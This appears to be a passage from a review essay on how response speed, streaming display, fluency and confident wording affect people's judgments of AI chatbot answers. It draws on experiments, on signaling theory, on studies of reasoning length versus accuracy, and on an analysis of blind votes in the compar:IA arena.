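In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) had people watch responses in real time. They ran seven preregistered experiments, with 506 participants after exclusions. In the first, participants watched another person and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped patch, and rated from 0 to 100 how confident each seemed. The same model of an earlier participant's behavior generated the choices and response times for both, so the two differed only in how the researchers presented them.

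Slower choices seemed less confident, even after accounting for how difficult the choice was and whether it was correct. This was true for both the person and the robot, but the effect was about a quarter stronger for the robot. Only three of the seven experiments tested response time this way. The other two of these three used questions about which country had the larger population and photographs of faces showing emotions, with response times of up to 12 seconds. Slower answers also seemed less confident in those experiments.

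The robot also seemed more confident overall, averaging 54 against 46 for the person. The machine still seemed more confident when both responded with machine-like speed and regularity (64 against 52), when the researchers called it a computer algorithm and removed the pictures (57 against 48), and when the questions were about population (63 against 59). In another experiment, 52 participants made choices and could revise them after seeing advice. They changed their minds more often when the advice supposedly came from an algorithm. There was no overall difference when the task was to identify emotions, which people may not expect machines to do especially well.

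Colombatto and Fleming tested that explanation by showing 57 participants two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both were then right 65% of the time, but participants still rated the formerly better one about four points more confident. A reputation for accuracy can therefore make a machine seem more confident in its later answers than its behavior warrants.

Slowness did not help machines in these results or in those of Efendić and colleagues. Slow people looked less confident in one set of results and more accurate in the other, but these findings are compatible because confidence and accuracy are different judgments. A customer may think that a hesitant pharmacist is unsure and also that the eventual answer is more reliable because the pharmacist took time to think.

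### Waiting for a chatbot's first word

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, tested real waits in an ordinary chat interface. They analyzed data from 240 American adults who already used AI assistants. Each participant completed three tasks with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Some did creative tasks, such as devising a slogan, and others did advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who was thinking of quitting a job. The first word of each answer appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group, and the rest streamed at a fixed rate. Afterwards, participants rated seven qualities of the assistant's answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

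People who waited nine or 20 seconds rated answers as more thoughtful (averages of 6.09 and 6.11) than people who waited two seconds (5.76). The nine-second group also rated answers as more useful than the two-second group did (6.44 versus 6.19), while the 20-second group's usefulness ratings did not differ reliably from either. Each of these three differences is about 0.3 standard deviations. Delay had no reliable effect on trust, which averaged between 5.80 and 6.19 across the combinations of delay and task, or on ratings of clarity, relevance, understanding or how well the answers met expectations.

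The result for thoughtfulness is stronger than the one for usefulness. Testing seven ratings makes a chance difference more likely, so a standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.007. Thoughtfulness, at 0.007, is right at that limit, and usefulness, at 0.028, is well above it. The study also does not rule out an effect on trust, since it would have had roughly a one-in-five chance of missing one as large as the effect on thoughtfulness.

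Participants' comments suggest why the delay mattered. Of the 140 who noticed a delay and described its influence, 31% said the AI was thinking or processing, and 45% said the delay had made little or no difference. One person in the 20-second group wondered whether the internet had cut out. Some participants may have mentioned thinking because the question listed thoughtfulness among the qualities to comment on, but they had already given their ratings by then.

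People sent about as many prompts and copied about as much text whether they waited 2 seconds or 20 for a response, although a few said they packed more into each prompt to avoid waiting again.

### Could the excluded participants have changed the result?

Tan and colleagues excluded 63 of the 303 people who had otherwise qualified, about a fifth, because their typical wait was more than 20% longer than it should have been. This limit was much stricter for short delays, allowing an extra 0.4 seconds in the two-second group, 1.8 in the nine-second group and 4 in the 20-second group.

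The way the software produced the delays probably made this worse. The server began generating an answer immediately and held it back until the assigned time had passed. If the model needed three seconds to start, a participant in the two-second group would wait longer than the limit allowed, while one in the 20-second group would still get the answer on time. So most of the exclusions could well have come from the two-second group. Tan and colleagues don't report how many came from each. The final groups were almost equal, at 79, 80 and 81 people, which would suggest even losses if the groups had started out equal. But the researchers may have recruited extra people to replace those they excluded.

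Uneven exclusions would matter if the excluded people would have given different ratings. For example, a model takes longer to start when it has more text to process, so the rule may have removed people who wrote long prompts and were more involved in the task. Even if all 63 excluded people had come from the two-second group, they would have needed to rate thoughtfulness at about 6.5 on average to raise that group's average to the nine-second group's. That is well above the average in any group, so exclusions probably did not create the whole difference, but they could still have made a smaller difference look statistically reliable.

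People who quit partway through could have introduced a similar bias. If impatient participants were more likely to quit when every answer took 20 seconds, those who remained would be unusually tolerant of waiting. The best way to check whether the exclusions biased the results would be to compare the assigned delay groups using everyone who finished, including those excluded for waiting too long.

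### Shorter waits and spoken answers

Lavnikevich reviews earlier chatbot experiments, which had mixed results. Moon (1999) found that a computer's messages were more persuasive after a wait of 5 to 10 seconds than after a shorter or longer one. Holtgraves and colleagues (2007) found that a chatbot seemed more reliable when it replied after one second than after ten. Gnewuch and colleagues (2018) found that a customer service chatbot seemed more human and left people more satisfied when its delays depended on the complexity of the message than when it replied almost instantly. These systems were far less capable than current chatbots, so users had different reasons to be suspicious of a slow or instant reply.

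Age may matter too. In a 2025 experiment by Wang and Lo, adults aged 18 to 23 were more satisfied with a companion chatbot that replied instantly, while those aged 56 to 81 felt more comfortable with one that took 10 to 60 seconds.

People seem less patient when an answer is spoken. Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, had participants talk to characters in virtual reality, with response delays of 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Longer delays made the experience worse, especially beyond four seconds. People usually reply to each other in under a third of a second, so a 6.5-second silence is far longer than normal in speech, though unremarkable in a text chat.

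Some characters filled the silence with a thinking gesture and a phrase such as "Hmm, let's see...", which made the delay seem shorter. A loading icon with a processing sound did not significantly help. This qualifies the labor illusion, since both signals indicated that the system was busy. A loading icon shows less of the work than a travel site's display of its search, and it fits into a conversation less naturally than "hmm" does.

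### Does perceived difficulty explain the differences?

The table shows how people judged slower answers in the main experiments.

| Study | Who or what answered | How people learned the time | Judgment of slower answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vuillaume and colleagues | Person | Watched | Less confident |
| Colombatto and Fleming | Person or machine | Watched | Less confident |
| Efendić and colleagues | Person | Read a description | More accurate |
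| Efendić and colleagues | Algorithm | Read a description | Less accurate |
| Tan and colleagues | Chatbot | Waited | More thoughtful, no reliable change in trust |

Perceived difficulty could explain much of this. If people think forecasting sales is easy for a computer but giving career advice is hard, a delay should make StatCast look worse and a chatbot look better. The fourth study by Efendić and colleagues tested part of this idea in two experiments with 100 people each. Participants read that a prediction was easy because nine or ten pieces of information were available, or very difficult because there were only one or two. When the prediction was difficult, slow answers seemed more accurate in both experiments. When it was easy, slow answers seemed less accurate in one experiment, and speed made no difference in the other.

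Efendić and colleagues conclude that response time works similarly for people and algorithms once the difficulty is explicit, but their data support only part of this. Difficulty did shift judgments in the same direction for both, but being slow still helped the colleague more than the algorithm. In standardized units, this difference was 0.36 in one experiment and 0.37 in the other, about as large as the effect of difficulty (0.45 and 0.26). The explanation could still hold if participants believed that even a very difficult prediction was easier for an algorithm, but testing that would require asking them. "Difficult" is also ambiguous here. A forecast from one or two facts is uncertain, but there is less information to work through, so it isn't obvious why it should take longer.

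In a master's thesis, Lavnikevich tested the idea with real waits. Participants read simple and complex questions, sent them to a simulated AI system, and received a prewritten answer after either 0.4 or 6 seconds. They then decided whether they believed it. If people judge a delay by how hard the question is, they should believe fast answers to simple questions and slow answers to complex ones. Among 36 people using text, the averages tended in that direction, but the interaction between delay and complexity was not statistically significant. Among 34 people who heard the answers spoken, the interaction was also not significant, and people tended to believe the faster answers more for both kinds of question.

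Samples this small could easily miss a modest effect. The answers to complex questions were also about twice as long as the others, so length varied with complexity. Still, the delay clearly didn't dominate people's judgments. Participants knew that half the answers were wrong, yet they believed 64.7% of them in text and 68.2% in speech. Exploratory analyses suggested that the delay mattered more when people found it hard to tell whether an answer was correct. This is consistent with the greater reliance on speed among American football forecasters.

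Other evidence fits the explanation better. Kim and colleagues (2025), whose work Lavnikevich also summarizes, showed people recorded interactions in which ChatGPT recommended travel destinations after 2 or 8 seconds. People preferred the faster response when it listed 4 destinations, but not when it listed 30. They could see that a longer list takes more work, so they had a better reason to excuse the wait than people who only read that a forecast was difficult.

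Tan and colleagues did not ask participants how hard they thought the tasks were for an AI, so their results cannot settle the matter. Delay had similar effects on creative and advice tasks, but participants might have thought either kind was harder. The results may instead reflect what users have learned about chatbots. Several services now let people choose between a quick reply and a slower mode that works through a problem, so regular users have some reason to associate waiting with better answers, even though a busy server can also cause a delay. People who read a vignette about StatCast in 2020 had no such experience.

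## What do speed and polish reveal about whether an AI is right?

People often take a smooth answer as a sign that its author knows the subject. Philosophers have asked when they are entitled to. The novice considered by Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, hears two experts disagree about a subject too technical to assess directly. The novice can't tell whether the evidence each expert cites is true, or how well it supports the conclusion, but can still watch how the two of them argue. If one expert rebuts every objection and the other leaves objections unanswered, Goldman thinks the novice has some reason to credit the first with more expertise. He adds that the "quickness and smoothness" of the replies may be a further sign, though a far weaker one. Spelled out, the inference runs like this:

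1. One expert replies to objections more quickly and smoothly than the other.
2. The best explanation is that this expert already knew the objections and had worked out replies.
3. An expert who has done that probably has a better command of the evidence.
4. The expert with the better command of the evidence is more likely to be right.
5. So this expert's conclusion is more likely to be true.

Goldman himself warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Coaching can also produce a smooth performance, so where coaching is common, smoothness is poor evidence of mastery. He also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who pointed out in 1998 that demeanor is an especially bad guide where there is a lucrative market for it. Adversarial courts are an example, because each side has reason to pay for witnesses who seem convincing.

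A chatbot's speed and polish have even more possible explanations besides accuracy. A language model writes smoothly because its developers trained it on vast amounts of edited prose, and it may answer quickly because it runs on fast hardware. Developers who train on preference labels also have a reason to improve a model's demeanor. Inferring accuracy from speed and polish depends on a contrast between two speakers, so it can't help a user choose between two chatbots that write equally well.

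In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) doubts that novices can use such criteria to settle real disputes. Smooth rebuttals show rhetorical skill and familiarity with a debate, and an industry spokesman who disputes climate science may have both. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. He finds the same problem with Goldman's other criteria. Agreement among experts, for instance, is stronger evidence when they haven't just copied one another, but telling reasonable reliance on colleagues from groupthink requires knowledge of the field. Levy concludes that the criteria mostly help people who already trust good sources.

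This objection is strongest when someone is trying to mislead the novice. It doesn't show that smoothness is always uninformative, and Goldman claims only that it is a tenuous sign. We need evidence to establish its cue validity, or how reliable a sign it is, for a particular kind of source. AI users also have an advantage over Levy's novice because they can ask a chatbot questions from their own field and check its answers, although a good record on tax law is only weak evidence that it will be right about drug doses.

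### Is it reasonable to believe what is easy to read?

The psychologists Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, defend the habit of believing statements that feel easy to process. They set a modest standard, on which a way of judging truth is justified if it gives the right answer more than half the time. Their argument starts from Bayes' theorem:

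P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) ÷ [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

They consider only statements a person has met before, and assume that repetition makes true and false ones equally fluent. The two fluency terms then cancel, leaving P(true). A fluent statement is therefore more likely to be true than false if most of the statements the person has met are true.

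Reber and Unkelbach give several reasons to think this condition usually holds. People mostly say what they believe, and while there are many wrong figures for the height of a pyramid, there is only one right one, so it should come up most often. In one experiment, participants judged about 60% of repeated statements true. If 90% of the repeated statements are true, people who accept 60% of them will be right 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time.

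That meets the standard, but accepting every statement would have been right 90% of the time. The calculation justifies a general readiness to believe what people say. It doesn't show that fluency helps anyone pick out the false statements, and it can't under the assumption that true and false statements are equally fluent. Reber and Unkelbach suggest that false statements may be less fluent because they fit less well with what people already know, which would make fluency a better cue, but they had no direct evidence for this.

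One of their reviewers calculated an example of the opposite case. In it, only one in 1,000 of all possible statements is true. A third of the true statements are fluent, compared with one in 1,000 of the false ones. A fluent statement then has about a one-in-four chance of being true, which is 250 times the chance for a statement picked at random, but it is still probably false.

Suppose a chatbot gives the right answer 90% of the time. If all its answers are equally polished, a user who accepts a polished answer will usually be right, but polish doesn't help the user tell right answers from wrong ones. Now suppose that 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones are polished. Because most answers are polished, a lack of polish is more informative than polish: it lowers the probability that an answer is right from 90% to 69%, while polish raises it to only 91%.

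The argument for trusting fluency is also mainly about repetition. A claim can become familiar because many people have found it to be true, but a text can be well formatted without anyone having checked its claims. Readers often don't notice why a text feels easy to read, so they may treat ease that comes from polish as if it came from familiarity.

But when people learn to associate ease with falsehood, they can apply that lesson to other sources of ease. In a 2007 experiment by Unkelbach, participants who had learned to distrust clear print also distrusted repeated statements. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* also supports the view that people learn from their surroundings what ease indicates. So people who encountered many fluent falsehoods, and found out that they were false, could in principle learn to discount fluency.

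### What happens when polish becomes cheap?

Polish can be informative when it is costly to produce, especially when it costs competent people less. The economist Michael Spence developed this idea in 1973 to explain how job applicants signal their ability. Suppose a carefully tailored application is worth an extra $20 in expected earnings. Writing it takes $10 worth of a strong applicant's time and $30 worth of a weak applicant's, so only the strong applicant writes one, and employers can learn something from it. If software cuts the cost to $1 for both, both will send one, and employers can no longer tell them apart.

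*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how closely applications for coding work were tailored to the job posting on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. Before language models were widely used, a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted completion.

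In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same website around April 2023, when it gave some members a tool that wrote applications for them. Using the tool made applications 1.31 standard deviations more tailored, and people whose earlier applications were less tailored gained the most. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer then fell by 51.8%. It fell even for applications written without the tool, which makes sense because employers couldn't see who had used it. The correlation between replies and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%, which could make it harder for newcomers to get started.

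The wider damage is less certain. When Galdin and Silbert simulated hiring without any written signals, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion after the tool arrived, but they looked at only about five months.

A similar change has occurred in science, where the cue appears to have reversed. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored the complexity of preprints' writing by sentence length and syllables per word. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among papers that showed no sign of AI assistance, but a lower chance among those that appeared to be AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine-learning conference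 showed the same pattern.

The reversal may have happened because researchers with weaker results relied more on AI to write them up. The study can't test this, since it detected AI use only from the wording of abstracts. Its data also end in June 2024, so many of the newer papers had had little time to pass peer review. Long words and sentences are also only one aspect of writing style.

In all these cases, people use AI to write on their own behalf. When a chatbot answers a question directly, it can write polished prose about as easily whether its claims are right or wrong, so there is even less reason to expect polish to distinguish the two. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, add that a search engine returns several documents for the user to compare, while a chatbot merges them into a single fluent answer.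 Material from a badly written forum post and a hospital's web page may then appear in the same even prose. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that people come to rely on plausible wording instead of evaluating the claims. This is an argument about how people use these systems rather than a measurement, and it doesn't imply that the answers are usually wrong.

### Why does an AI answer take as long as it does?

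Speed has a different problem as a cue, because several unrelated things affect it. A request may first have to wait in a queue for a free machine. The machine then processes the input, including any attached documents and the conversation so far. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many now write a long stretch of reasoning before they start on the answer. Users often can't see this reasoning in full. The total time is roughly

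latency = queueing + input processing + (reasoning tokens + output tokens) ÷ tokens per second.

Reasoning can make up most of the wait for an AI's answer. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) notes that users of reasoning models routinely wait tens of seconds for the first word.

Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 400-token answer, with no queue. At 80 tokens a second, the answer starts after 25 seconds and ends after 30. On hardware that produces 240 tokens a second, the whole response takes 10 seconds. If the company has stored the answer from an earlier request, it can appear at once. The text is identical each time, so it is equally likely to be right, and any difference in how competent the system seems is due to the hardware or the stored copy.

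The pause before an AI's first word includes time spent queueing, processing the input and generating reasoning tokens, and only the last of these is anything like thinking time. When a user asks the same service similar questions at a quiet hour, the length of the pause may give a fair idea of how much reasoning went into each answer. It is a much weaker guide for comparing two companies' chatbots, because their hardware may differ as well.

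### Slower models can be better while slower answers are worse

Even if waiting time measured reasoning perfectly, it could point in opposite directions depending on the comparison. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Quicker half of its answers | Slower half of its answers | All its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 seconds, 80% right | 15 seconds, 60% right | 10 seconds, 70% right |
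| Model B | 20 seconds, 95% right | 60 seconds, 75% right | 40 seconds, 85% right |

Model B is slower and more accurate than Model A, so someone choosing between them would be right to associate waiting with quality. But within each model, slower answers are 20 percentage points less accurate than quicker ones. This could easily happen if hard questions led to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. Someone who pooled all the answers without knowing which model wrote them would find almost no relationship between speed and accuracy, since the correlation across the four groups is about −0.05.

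None of this shows whether the extra reasoning helps. Suppose Model B would get only 50% of its slow questions right if it were stopped after 20 seconds. The other 40 seconds would then raise its accuracy on those questions to 75%, even though its slow answers would still be less accurate than its quick ones. Similarly, patients who spend longer in hospital are often sicker, but that doesn't mean the treatment harmed them.

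### Does longer reasoning go with better answers?

Zhai and colleagues gave four reasoning models 150 competition math problems, three times each, and divided each model's 450 answers into ten groups by length. The table shows the percentage correct in three of those groups.

| Model | Shortest tenth | Most accurate tenth | Longest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% | 93.3% | 44.4% |
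| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84.4% | 91.1% | 24.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 84.4% | 93.3% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.3% | 100.0% | 84.4% |

For DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller model trained on its outputs, an unusually long answer was a strong sign of error. Zhai and colleagues describe Qwen3 as having essentially no relationship between length and accuracy, but this depends heavily on the longest tenth of answers. Accuracy had fallen to 68.9% in the second-longest tenth. Each tenth contains only 45 answers, so differences of about ten points could be chance.

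The experiment also limited answers to 8,192 tokens, and a model that reaches the limit before giving its answer will usually be marked wrong. That probably explains some of DeepSeek-R1's fall. Qwen3's longest answers reportedly averaged 8,898 words, more than would fit within the limit, so the limit may not have applied to all four models in the same way. This may also explain some of the difference between models.

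Truncation only partly explains why wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found this pattern in nearly every model tested, even well below the maximum length. *MolecularIQ* (2026) found the same on chemistry questions among the ten best models it tested.

Harder questions don't fully explain why wrong answers tend to come with longer reasoning. *SEER* (2025) examined repeated attempts at a single coding problem, which holds difficulty constant. In a model with 7 billion parameters, failed attempts had a median of 9,489 reasoning tokens, compared with 8,296 for successful ones, and two larger models showed a similar pattern. One problem is weak evidence for a general claim, but the result suggests that a model can go wrong and then keep writing.

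Very short reasoning can also be a bad sign. *ThinknCheck* (2026) tested a small model that checks claims against source documents and found that it was most accurate when its reasoning was of medium length. When its reasoning was very short, the model tended to approve claims that merely shared words with the source. It rejected too many supported claims when its reasoning was very long.

*KAIO* (2025) found clear exceptions on difficult Korean questions. GPT-5 averaged 8,807 tokens when it was right and 5,532 when it was wrong, and Qwen3-32B averaged 10,931 and 6,570, respectively. Most of the other models showed no detectable difference. A user would therefore need to know both the model and the kind of question to judge whether a long wait suggests a right answer or a wrong one. Most of these results come from small models or ones released in 2025, and the pattern may differ in newer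 systems.

Experiments that change how long a model reasons better show whether the extra time helps. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that GPT models became less accurate on a hard test of reasoning about people's beliefs about one another's beliefs when their reasoning-effort setting was raised. When the researchers capped the reasoning of open models, the best cap on that test was 1,000 tokens for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and 2,000 for a 32-billion-parameter one. On another test, the larger model did best with 1,000. A separate paper, *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), compared longer and shorter reasoning on the same math questions and found that the effect of length depended on the question's difficulty.

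Much of the waiting may be unnecessary even when the answer is right. Zhai and colleagues took reasoning that had led to correct answers, cut it off after each step, and made the model answer immediately. Depending on the model and test, an average of 61% to 93% of the steps came after the model could first give the right answer. These figures probably overstate the waste a little, because some early answers will have been lucky guesses. Still, the participants in Tan and colleagues' experiment who rated delayed chatbot answers as more thoughtful would often be giving credit for steps that made no difference.

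### Does a confident answer deserve more confidence?

A confident tone is the part of polish most likely to be informative, since people use it to tell each other how sure they are. Researchers test whether the same is true of AI by asking a model how confident it is and comparing its stated confidence with its accuracy. They can also compare its stated confidence with the probability the model assigned to its answer while generating it, which ordinary users rarely see.

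*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy and with the probabilities they had assigned, using a ten-option multiple-choice test on which they got only 16% to 29% of questions right. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above those probabilities. The gap with accuracy could be this large only because these were weak models on a hard test. A model that is right 90% of the time can't overstate its accuracy by more than ten points.

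An overconfident model's stated confidence can still be useful. If a model assigns 95% confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time, and 85% to answers that are right 50% of the time, a user can learn to prefer the more confident ones. But if it assigns 95% to every answer, the user can't use those figures to tell which answers are more likely to be right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites research in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, gave a figure near the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong.

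*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the confidence of a model's wording rises and falls with its internal probabilities but is consistently too high. Confident wording could therefore serve as a weak way to rank answers. However, the tone of the user's prompt can raise the stated confidence without bringing it closer to those probabilities, so two people who ask the same question in different tones might get differently confident answers.

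Confidence stated as a percentage also differs from confidence conveyed by tone. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) notes that researchers have often treated numerical scores and hedging words as interchangeable, while studying refusals to answer separately. Most chatbot users see words, so results about percentages may not help them interpret "probably" or "clearly".

In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) compared 75 essays by four AI models with 150 by human experts and non-experts. The AI essays used more rhetoric relative to the words that tied their claims to evidence. They grouped things in threes nearly twice as often as the experts' essays did, and used about twice as many phrases that sound cautious but don't specify what is uncertain, such as general remarks about complexity. But the models had been prompted to take a clear position and engage honestly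 with uncertainty, which may have encouraged such phrases. Bakhshi also didn't check whether the essays' claims were true, so the results can't show that this style goes with error.

A coherent explanation can also accompany a wrong diagnosis or a failed fix. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested language models on two technical tasks: making compiled code run better and choosing settings for machine learning. On the task where causes were hard to observe, the models' actions often worked although their explanations were wrong, with a gap of 31 percentage points. On the task where causes were easier to see, the models often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it, with a gap of 30 points in the other direction. The explanations were coherent in both cases, so a reader couldn't have told from the prose whether to distrust the diagnosis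 or the remedy. The study covered only two tasks, so how common this is remains hard to know, and the 61-point difference between the two gaps has a 95% confidence interval of 33 to 91 points.

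## Does the way an answer appears on screen change blind votes?

Chen and colleagues analyzed blind votes from compar:IA, a chatbot arena that the French government runs, and found that answers appearing almost at once usually lost to answers visitors could watch unfold. The team behind the site had expected the votes to favor quick models. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) warn that people may see faster responses as "more fluent or reliable", whatever they contain.

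The site opened in October 2024, requires no account, and has many users in schools and universities. As on Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Neither answer appears until both models have started writing. The two then start to appear together, and each streams as its model writes it. Visitors can vote for one answer or call the two equal, and can add tags such as "complete" or "incorrect".

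### A random draw between fresh and stored answers

In March 2026 the developers began storing answers to save money. If a visitor's opening question matched one that the same model had recently answered, the site randomly either had the model write a new answer, which streamed as usual, or replayed a stored one.

The developers wanted replays to look like ordinary streaming, so the software sent longer stored texts in about fifteen pieces, with a pause of 0.2 seconds after each. But a server bug cut the pause short whenever the other answer produced text. The median replay therefore finished in 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for fresh answers to the same set of questions.

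Ordinary comparisons of fast and slow answers mix the effect of speed with differences between questions and models. The draw avoids this problem because, for a given model and question, chance decided whether a visitor saw a replay or a fresh answer. The two groups of visitors should therefore not have differed systematically. Chen and colleagues compared them on time of day, previous use of the site and several other characteristics, and found differences close to zero. The answers were also very similar. Replays were 1.3% longer, but that is more likely to have helped than hurt them, since raters tend to favor longer answers.

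The public data mark which answers were replays, but not which fresh answers the site could have replaced with one, so Chen and colleagues used the site's code and earlier conversations to work out which answers were eligible for the draw. They found 11,699 eligible answers, of which 65% were replays. This reconstruction is imperfect because the public data leave out some conversations, including those with personal information. Chen and colleagues excluded the 6% of replays for which the data contain no earlier answer from the same model to the same question. Stricter eligibility rules barely changed the results.

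### Instant answers lost votes

In the 474 votes where people picked either a replay or a fresh answer, they picked the replay only 22% of the time. After accounting for the question and the models, Chen and colleagues estimated that being a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval of about 17 to 34).

A drop from 50% to 24% equals about 200 points on the usual leaderboard scale. A model would lose that much if its answers always appeared all at once while its opponents' answers always streamed. The effect on compar:IA's own leaderboard was presumably much smaller, because only about 12% of conversations in the study period included an eligible answer, and the draw applied to every model.

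These figures leave out ties, which made up 36% of the votes in the sample. If a tie counts as half a win, replays lowered an answer's win rate by 15.9 points. Replays didn't detectably change how many visitors voted, so there is little sign that the drop came from a change in who voted.

Differences in wording can't explain the penalty either. Many stored texts streamed for one visitor and were then replayed for others, and Chen and colleagues found 265 that had received decisive votes in both forms. On average, the same text won 57% of these votes when it streamed and 29% when the site replayed it. This comparison wasn't randomized, because a text had to stream before the site could replay it. But the median gap between the two was less than an hour, so little else is likely to have changed. Stored answers can go out of date, but the penalty was still 24.7 points when questions about dates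 and current events were excluded.

Voters explained their choices in terms of content. Compared with the fresh answer beside it, a replay was 21 points less likely to be tagged "complete", 13 points more likely to be tagged "superficial" and 8 points more likely to be tagged "incorrect". The gaps were similar for the identical texts. But the tags are optional, and visitors choose them along with their vote. Someone who voted for the other answer might tick "incorrect" to justify the choice without doubting any particular claim, so the tags are weak evidence that instant display makes people think an answer's facts are wrong.

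A replay might also lose because it looks static next to an answer that is still appearing. Chen and colleagues checked this using the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that visitors can give to a single answer. When both answers were fresh, 5.6% received a thumbs-up. The rate for replays was 3.0 percentage points lower when the other answer was fresh, and 1.4 points lower when the other answer was also a replay. The contrast therefore seems to increase the penalty, but replays receive fewer thumbs-ups even without it.

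It is less clear whether the result extends to other questions. The draw took place only when someone repeated an earlier question, so the sample contains many short, common questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" The ten most common account for 62% of the eligible answers. Visitors who already know the answer, or are doing a classroom exercise, may pay more attention to presentation than people who need help with a problem. The penalty appeared for both short and long answers. It was 19 points when the two answers averaged under 300 characters and 48 points when they averaged over 1,500, but a direct test of whether it grew with length was inconclusive.

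### Does extra waiting help an answer that streams?

If people gave an answer credit for taking time, slower streaming answers should win more votes. Chen and colleagues tested this with delays caused by congestion, when many people use the same service at once:

1. For each model in each month, they estimated how long an answer normally took, given the length of its text and reasoning.
2. They calculated how much longer or shorter each answer had actually taken.
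3. Some kinds of answer might be slow because of their content, so they also measured how slow the same model had been for other visitors that day.
4. They tested whether answers won more or fewer votes when their model was having a slow day compared with other models.

A busy day slows a model for everyone, whatever they ask, so how slow the model was for other visitors is a better guide to the effect of waiting than how long a single answer took. On busy days, prompts were not longer than usual and visitors were not more experienced, but answers contained slightly less reasoning.

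The analysis covered 324,029 conversations in which both answers streamed, with a median time of 20 seconds per answer. Doubling the time had no detectable effect on an answer's chance of winning (95% confidence interval from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4). A longer time is unlikely to help an answer much, but it could moderately reduce its chance of winning, as some alternative versions of the analysis found. The estimate for doubling is an extrapolation, because a typical change in congestion lengthened answers' times by only about 10%.

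Tan and colleagues found that a delay before the first word can make a chatbot seem more thoughtful. They did not test delays later in the response, which congestion could also cause.

Long waits did make visitors less likely to ask another question. After the first pair of answers, 23.1% of visitors asked one, and each doubling of the wait lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points. The estimate based on congestion was similar, though only just distinguishable from zero. Nearly all of the drop came from very long waits. In the slowest tenth of conversations, where the median wait was 111 seconds, visitors were 3.6 points less likely to continue than in the fastest tenth. Across the eight fastest tenths, where median waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds, the differences were less than half a point.

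Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in WildChat, which gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to collect their conversations. They analyzed about 4.4 million replies from April 2023 to July 2025, comparing models that people used within the same hour. Users sent another message after 39.2% of replies. According to the congestion estimate, raising the median wait from 6 to about 18 seconds would lower that share by 1.8 percentage points.

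The WildChat result may not apply to newer models. It came mainly from GPT-3.5 and from replies later in a conversation, and the congestion estimate for GPT-4-class models was indistinguishable from zero. Most of the drop on WildChat also occurred between the fastest tenth of replies and the next fastest, unlike the pattern on compar:IA.

More users stopped asking questions on slow days, probably because of the wait. Users may also stop because they have found what they needed, but congestion is unlikely to make answers more satisfying.

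### Inferred effort or easier reading?

Two explanations fit these results. People may value an instant answer less because it seems to have taken less work, as in the labor illusion. Or they may find text easier to follow when it appears at a readable pace, and be more likely to skim it when it appears all at once. The voters' tags fit both, because an answer could seem superficial if it looked effortless or if the voter had only skimmed it.

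Both explanations also fit the lack of benefit from extra waiting. Once text streams more slowly than people read, slowing it further doesn't make it easier to follow. It is less clear why a slower stream wouldn't look like harder work, but in the original labor-illusion experiments, showing the same work for longer did not make people value the service more.

Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether readers prefer unfolding text because they infer effort from it or because it is easier to read. All readers would see the same answer over the same total time, but it would unfold at a readable pace for some and arrive mostly in a final burst for others. Half of each group would also learn that software sets the pace, regardless of how much work the model did. If inferred effort explains the preference, this information should weaken it without making the text less comfortable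 to read. The information should make no difference if the preference comes from easier reading.

A weaker preference would be more informative than an unchanged one. An unchanged preference could mean that people can't put aside an impression of effort. They might disbelieve the explanation, or believe it and still be influenced by the display, as may have happened with Oppenheimer's ornate font. Asking readers afterwards how much work they thought the model had done would help rule this out.

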